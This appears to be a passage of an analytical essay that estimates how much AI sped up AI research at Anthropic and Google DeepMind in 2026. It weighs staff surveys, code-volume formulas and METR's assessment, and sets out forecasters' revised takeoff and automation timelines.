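According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied mainly on the February survey of 16 people to conclude that Opus 4.6 could not easily replace the company's entry-level researchers. METR (2026) thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, citing its size, its framing, its coarse questions and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, adds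 that Anthropic's surveys are informal and tend to over-represent the staff who use AI most.

That same month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a figure on the Dwarkesh Podcast that sounds much lower: coding models were providing perhaps a 15 to 20% "total factor" speed-up, compared with about 5% six months earlier. If he meant overall AI progress, this is equivalent to a serial labor acceleration of about 1.45x to 1.6x under Greenblatt's 2026 formula, which would put Amodei's estimate much closer to Greenblatt's than to those of his own staff.

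The surveys might still be informative about the trend. From September to April, the reported gain, meaning the uplift minus one, rose from 0.25 to 3. The AI Futures Project points out that this is more than three doublings in seven months, and that exaggeration could explain it only if the exaggeration was also growing. This would be more convincing if Anthropic had asked the same people the same question each time. Measured from the August survey instead, the gain doubled about every three months rather than every two. Kokotajlo chose a doubling time of five months, partly out of deference to Greenblatt and a colleague, who both thought growth was slower.

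By autumn the reported uplift was higher again. Ajeya Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12x from the company's internal models. She notes that this is close to the roughly 10x she thought necessary to explain the faster progress described in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The 12x figure is weaker evidence than the surveys, and all the doubts about what the 4x meant apply to it too.

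### Working from the amount of code

Kwa's July 2026 note starts from Anthropic's report that its engineers merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Kwa asked what the increase would imply for a researcher's total output if each line were worth as much as before. He stressed that others at METR disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion.

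He treats a researcher's output as a combination of code and everything else, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. With a Cobb-Douglas formula,

uplift = (increase in code)^β × (increase in other work)^(1−β),

where β is the share of working time that went into coding before AI. Kwa set β at one half, roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and assumed that AI gives no help with other work. The uplift is then 8^0.5, or about 2.8x. This is a serial measure, so one can compare it with Greenblatt's 1.55x.

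Kwa found that an eightfold rise in total code implies about the same uplift whether code is a poor or a good substitute for other work. This matters because more code may be of little use if researchers don't also have more ideas to test. He used a CES formula, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between code and other work, and assumed that researchers divide their time so as to get the most research done. If σ is 0.5, code is a poor substitute, and people whose coding speeds up move their time to other things. Coding must then have become 23 times as fast per hour for total code to have risen eightfold, and the uplift is 2.75x. If σ is 2, people spend most of their time coding, so 4.8 times as fast is enough, and the uplift is 2.91x. The results are similar because the larger speed-up is harder to exploit.

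This agreement is partly luck. When code output has risen by a factor of M, moving σ away from 1 changes the logarithm of the uplift by approximately

β(1−β) × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M] × (σ − 1).

When code can easily replace other work, a given coding speed-up is worth more, which is why the formula has a squared term. The subtracted term is needed because the same amount of code then implies a smaller speed-up. The two terms cancel when ln M is 2, or M is about 7.4, and Anthropic's 8x happens to be close to that.

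The weaker assumption is that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote an estimated 1.83 times as many lines per task when they could use AI (range 1.2 to 2.6). Dividing the 8x increase in code per person by 1.83 leaves 4.4x, for an uplift of about 2.1x. Kwa doubts that verbosity inflates the 8x figure by much more than a factor of two. Code per person was only 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI already wrote most of it, so verbosity doesn't explain most of the later rise to 8x.

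Engineers also produce code that they would never have bothered to write by hand. In Kwa's examples from METR, they built a tool to draw the dependencies between a project's tasks and redid a project's entire statistical method for a single check. He allows for this partly by separating low-stakes from high-stakes code and assuming that AI speeds up high-stakes code much less. That lowers the uplift to between 2.3x and 2.7x, or to around 2x with verbosity included. But AI surely also helps with work besides coding, and a speed-up of just 1.3x there would raise the basic estimate from 2.8x to 3.2x. His overall guess was about 2.5x from coding agents alone.

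The basic formula gives Greenblatt's 1.55x only if useful code rose to just 2.4 times its old level, which would mean that engineers got no value from about 70% of what they merged. That share is high but not absurd, given how easy it has become to produce code that nobody needs. For the spring of 2026, a serial labor acceleration between 1.5x and 2.5x fits the evidence better than the survey's 4x.

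Anthropic's next figures were far higher. The company stated in an October securities filing that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level, as Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). The 90% in the headline adds little, because Claude was already writing over 90% of the code when Anthropic published the 8x figure, according to The Decoder. The 45x looks more informative, and Kwa's basic formula converts it to an uplift of 6.7x. But 45 is far from 7.4, so the result now depends heavily on σ. The table compares Kwa's results for 8x with what his equations give for 45x.

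| σ | Uplift at 8x code | Time spent coding | Uplift at 45x code | Time spent coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.75x | 17% | 3.7x | 4% |
| 1 | 2.83x | 50% | 6.7x | 50% |
| 2 | 2.91x | 83% | 12.2x | 96% |

The top and bottom rows are hard to believe at 45x code, since engineers would be spending almost none or almost all of their time on code. Records of how they spend their time would narrow the range. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) looks at how that company's researchers spend theirs. Even with such records, the estimate would still depend on β, which Kwa admits is quite uncertain. Raising β from 0.4 to 0.6 increases the uplift from 2.3x to 3.5x at 8x code, and from 4.6x to 9.8x at 45x code.

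The value of a line has probably also fallen further. Kwa warned that if researchers' coding speeds up enough, they will have no time to read the code, which could make it even more bloated. Engineers at Anthropic now increasingly direct and review the work, so it is less clear what counts as time spent coding. If a third of the new code is as useful as the old and the rest is worthless, the 45x falls to 15x and the uplift to 3.9x. Even if every new line is as useful as the old ones, the basic formula gives the 12x that staff report only if AI has also made the other half of their work about 3.2 times as productive.

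## Has AI progress itself sped up, and what does that mean for takeoff?

Another way to judge AI's effect is to check whether a company's models are improving faster than they used to. This avoids guessing how long work would have taken without AI. But if progress has sped up, it's hard to tell why, because the companies have also been buying more chips and hiring more people.

### What METR found at Anthropic

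METR tried this at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

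METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It considered this highly uncertain and would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3x or 3x.

The main evidence METR could publish comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5x to 2.8x. Other methods gave estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x. With models from all developers included, the estimate was 1.4x. METR suggested that this gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

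Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos Preview and no other change in the rate of progress. He thinks the internal models rule this out. Including recent internal models also raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7x, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9x.

Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything non-public, removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Still, METR doesn't seem to have been looking for this result, since Mowshowitz writes that its team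 had not expected substantial acceleration.

Anthropic's figures were close to METR's. In a public document in August, the company said that AI had sped up its research substantially, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the document gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97x from one of the company's leading indicators.

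The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats it as a warning threshold. The company reaches it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but says those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

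This differs greatly from Anthropic's April estimate that doubling overall progress would take about ten times the uplift it then observed. The uplift that staff report has only tripled since, from 4x to about 12x. If METR is right about the pace and AI is the main cause, Greenblatt had good reason to doubt the April estimate.

A doubling on well-specified tasks may also overstate how quickly Anthropic is approaching full automation, because taste and judgment seem to improve more slowly. METR was uncertain how these scores relate to broader real-world ability, and noted that Anthropic's benchmarks were increasingly saturated.

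### How fast would the researchers have to be?

METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, asked what this implies about Anthropic's researchers. Greenblatt helped with her calculation, which is much like his formula in reverse.

Because better algorithms are only one source of progress, they have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before to double the overall pace. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times, because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain. She then gives labor and experiment compute equal weight, so labor has to speed up by the square of the research speed-up, or 4x to 9x.

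She raises this to about 10x because ideas get harder to find. Before AI helped much, hiring and chip purchases grew fast enough to offset that. A company that suddenly moves faster uses up the easy ideas faster, while its human workforce grows at about the old rate. AI's help therefore has to keep growing to hold progress at the new pace.

For illustration, suppose that each year of algorithmic progress at the old pace makes further progress 1.4 times as hard. After six months at 2.5 times that pace, the company has made 15 months of progress, nine months more than it would have made at the old pace. Further progress is then about 1.3 times as hard as it would have been, and the labor requirement rises from 6.25x to about 10x. If each year of progress made further progress twice as hard, the requirement would be about 18x. The 10x estimate is very sensitive to how quickly research gets harder,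 and Cotra accepts that the true figure could be substantially higher or lower.

METR's range matters at least as much. The table applies Greenblatt's April 2026 formula, assuming that AI caused 80% of the extra speed and that experiment compute stayed the same. It doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find.

| METR's estimate of progress | Progress with AI's part only | Labor speed-up required |
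|---|---|---|
| 1.4x (all developers' models) | 1.3x | 2.0x |
| 1.5x (low end of the interval) | 1.4x | 2.4x |
| 1.9x (main estimate) | 1.7x | 3.8x |
| 2.8x (high end of the interval) | 2.4x | 8.1x |

The low figures are compatible with the 1.5x to 2.5x that the evidence supported for spring 2026, especially as the models have improved since. The main estimate requires much more than that. It is also well above the 1.15x to 1.3x speedup in AI progress that, according to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected for 2026.

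### AI or more experiments?

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but compute for experiments may have contributed. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers faster, the company had a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute for their experiments. Once he accounts for this, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

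He uses Greenblatt's formula, though he says the conclusion doesn't depend on it. If labor and experiment compute both double, research progress doubles too. Labor has an exponent of 0.55, so it supplies 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. AI's share is therefore 55% of METR's 80%, or 44%.

If compute grew in step, doubling overall progress would take a labor speed-up of only 2.5x, instead of 5.3x. That would fit the evidence from the spring much better, though it would not fit the 12x that staff report.

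Tadepalli's argument relies on what Anthropic had reason to do. Experiment compute was already growing before October 2025, and that growth contributed to the earlier rate of progress. Only growth beyond that trend can explain an acceleration, so the best test would be to compare how fast the company's experiment compute grew before and after that date.

The estimate also depends on what counts as AI's contribution. If Anthropic bought extra chips because AI had made them more useful, then without AI it would have had neither the faster researchers nor the extra chips. If both count, 80% could still be right. Tadepalli's lower share is more relevant to takeoff, though, because the question there is how far AI labor can speed up research when the supply of chips can't keep up. He concludes that his result supports regulation that restricts compute for research.

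The timing is also a reason to doubt that AI caused most of the current acceleration. METR thought that causes other than AI had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. Greenblatt's estimate of a 1.55x labor speed-up in April 2026 implies that AI was making overall progress only about 1.2x as fast even then. If progress has been about twice as fast as before since October 2025, AI's contribution must have grown roughly as the other causes faded. That is possible but would be a convenient coincidence. Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI.

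### A different result at Google DeepMind

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organizational investment.

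A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said that recursive self-improvement, by which he meant AI helping to build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). His remark doesn't necessarily contradict the October report. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI could be doing much of the work needed to keep progress at its old pace. The lab's use of AI may also have improved in the meantime, or he may have been speaking loosely.

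Greenblatt had expected Google DeepMind to fall well behind Anthropic in its use of AI for engineering, so a difference between the two companies is not surprising. But the difference suggests that AI can write most of a company's code before the pace of progress visibly changes.

### How Greenblatt's forecasts moved

In November 2025, Greenblatt gave about a 6% chance that what Anthropic calls "powerful AI" would exist by early 2027. Anthropic had predicted that AI would by then match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, and he took this to include fully automating AI research. In Redwood Research's post on the prediction, he worked out that for it to come true, engineers would have to be working 1.8 times as fast in March 2026, almost 3 times as fast in June and 5 times as fast in September, and AI would have to fully automate research engineering in December.

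Greenblatt himself expected an engineering speed-up of about 1.75x by the end of 2026. He estimated that Anthropic reached that level in April, only about a month behind the schedule he had thought so unlikely. Anthropic then seems to have fallen further behind the schedule, which called for almost 3x in June. His later private estimate for research labor as a whole was 1.7x. The figure for engineering alone would have been higher, but probably not enough to match the schedule.

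In April 2026 Greenblatt raised his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a bit below 30%. According to Redwood Research's post on easy-to-verify tasks, he did so because successive models from Anthropic and OpenAI had beaten his expectations, as had AI's performance on very large software projects. He also expected a large increase in training compute during 2026. He had previously thought progress would be a bit slower in 2026 than in 2025, but now expected it to be a decent amount faster.

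His median date for AI research parity was still early 2031, about a year later than Cotra's at the time. Besides the slow improvement in taste, he expected compute growth to start slowing within about three years, as chip production or investment reached its limits. In August, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he put full automation of AI research at around 2030 or 2031.

Greenblatt had also said that if he came to believe serial labor acceleration at Anthropic was really 4x, his median for AI research parity would move from five years away to two and a half, or autumn 2028 counting from April 2026. Redwood Research adds that almost all of this change would come from concluding that AI was already further along than he had realized, and very little from faster progress after that.

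METR's main estimate nearly meets this condition, since it implies a 3.8x labor speed-up if experiment compute stayed on trend. If compute grew along with labor, as Tadepalli supposes, a labor speed-up of about 2.1x would explain the same estimate, and Greenblatt would have much less reason to move his dates earlier. A 4x speed-up in October would also be somewhat less surprising than one in April, because the models had improved in between.

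### How fast would takeoff be?

Greenblatt said on the podcast that, at the median, he expected AIs matching the best human researchers to produce four or five years' worth of AI progress in one year. He compared five years of progress to the jump from OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, to Anthropic's Mythos 5. He estimated that Mythos 5 took a little over a thousand times as much computing power to train as GPT-3. In a one-year takeoff, better algorithms would have to make up for most of that difference.

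The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, had been skeptical because he thought compute and data from human experts would hold AI back. He also suggested that the easy discoveries would be gone by 2030, leaving problems as deep as those at the frontier of mathematics. Greenblatt replied that machine learning is a much shallower field. He expected most of the work to be building complicated infrastructure and having good intuitions about experiments, and said that improvements usually add up without interfering with one another. The critic on LessWrong had argued nearly the opposite about combining improvements at full scale. After the discussion, Patel thought Greenblatt had made a pretty good case that such a speed-up was plausible.

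If METR's main estimate is right, Anthropic already makes about as much progress in one year as it used to make in two. Greenblatt's takeoff would then be only two or two and a half times as fast as current progress. Full automation would bring a less abrupt change than he expected in 2025, but people would have less time before it happens.

Cotra notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Cotra's reason for raising her labor estimate to 10x also makes compounding harder. AI's help has to grow just to keep progress at twice the old pace, and it has to grow even faster for progress to accelerate. One year of data at about 2x doesn't establish that it will grow that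 fast. METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life".

Greenblatt expects takeoff to be faster if it comes early. In April, his median date for AI research parity was about 3.5 years before his median date for AI that beats top experts at virtually everything, but he expected a gap of only about 1.75 years if parity arrived before 2035. The gap between the medians is longer partly because each step has some chance of taking a very long time, and these chances add up. It is also longer because the conditions that would bring parity early would probably speed up the next step too.

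### The AI Futures Project changes course twice

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts in both directions within a year. Its December 2025 model put the full automation of coding several years later than before, largely because the group expected less help from AI before then.

In November 2026, five days after METR published its assessment, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) sharply shortened the group's forecasts. All its contributors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the member who expected it soonest gave only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. The contributors also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

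Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research. Beliefs about early speed-ups therefore strongly influenced both revisions, and the forecast would be in doubt if AI turns out to have caused less than half of Anthropic's acceleration. Greenblatt's August dates were three or four years later, but he gave them before METR published.

### What people would say in the meantime

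Greenblatt also predicted that a long period of partial automation would confuse public debate. Some people would say the intelligence explosion, meaning runaway progress driven by AI doing AI research, had already happened and been harmless. Others would repeatedly announce full automation too soon.

Google DeepMind's October report describes a company where AI wrote most of the production code while progress continued at its usual rate, so it would be a mistake to treat AI-written code as the sign of an intelligence explosion. The report doesn't show that automated research is safe, though, because the AIs that would do that research don't yet exist.

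Something like the second mistake has occurred, in a forecast about code. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected AI to be writing 90% of code by September 2025 at the latest. That November, Greenblatt believed this had not happened, although the situation was somewhat complicated. Claude was writing that share of Anthropic's own code by the summer of 2026, when people were still directing most of the company's research. Anthropic's larger prediction, of powerful AI by early 2027, is still unresolved. Greenblatt proposed counting it as clearly wrong if AI obviously can't automate AI research, or most other remote work, by the start of July 2027.
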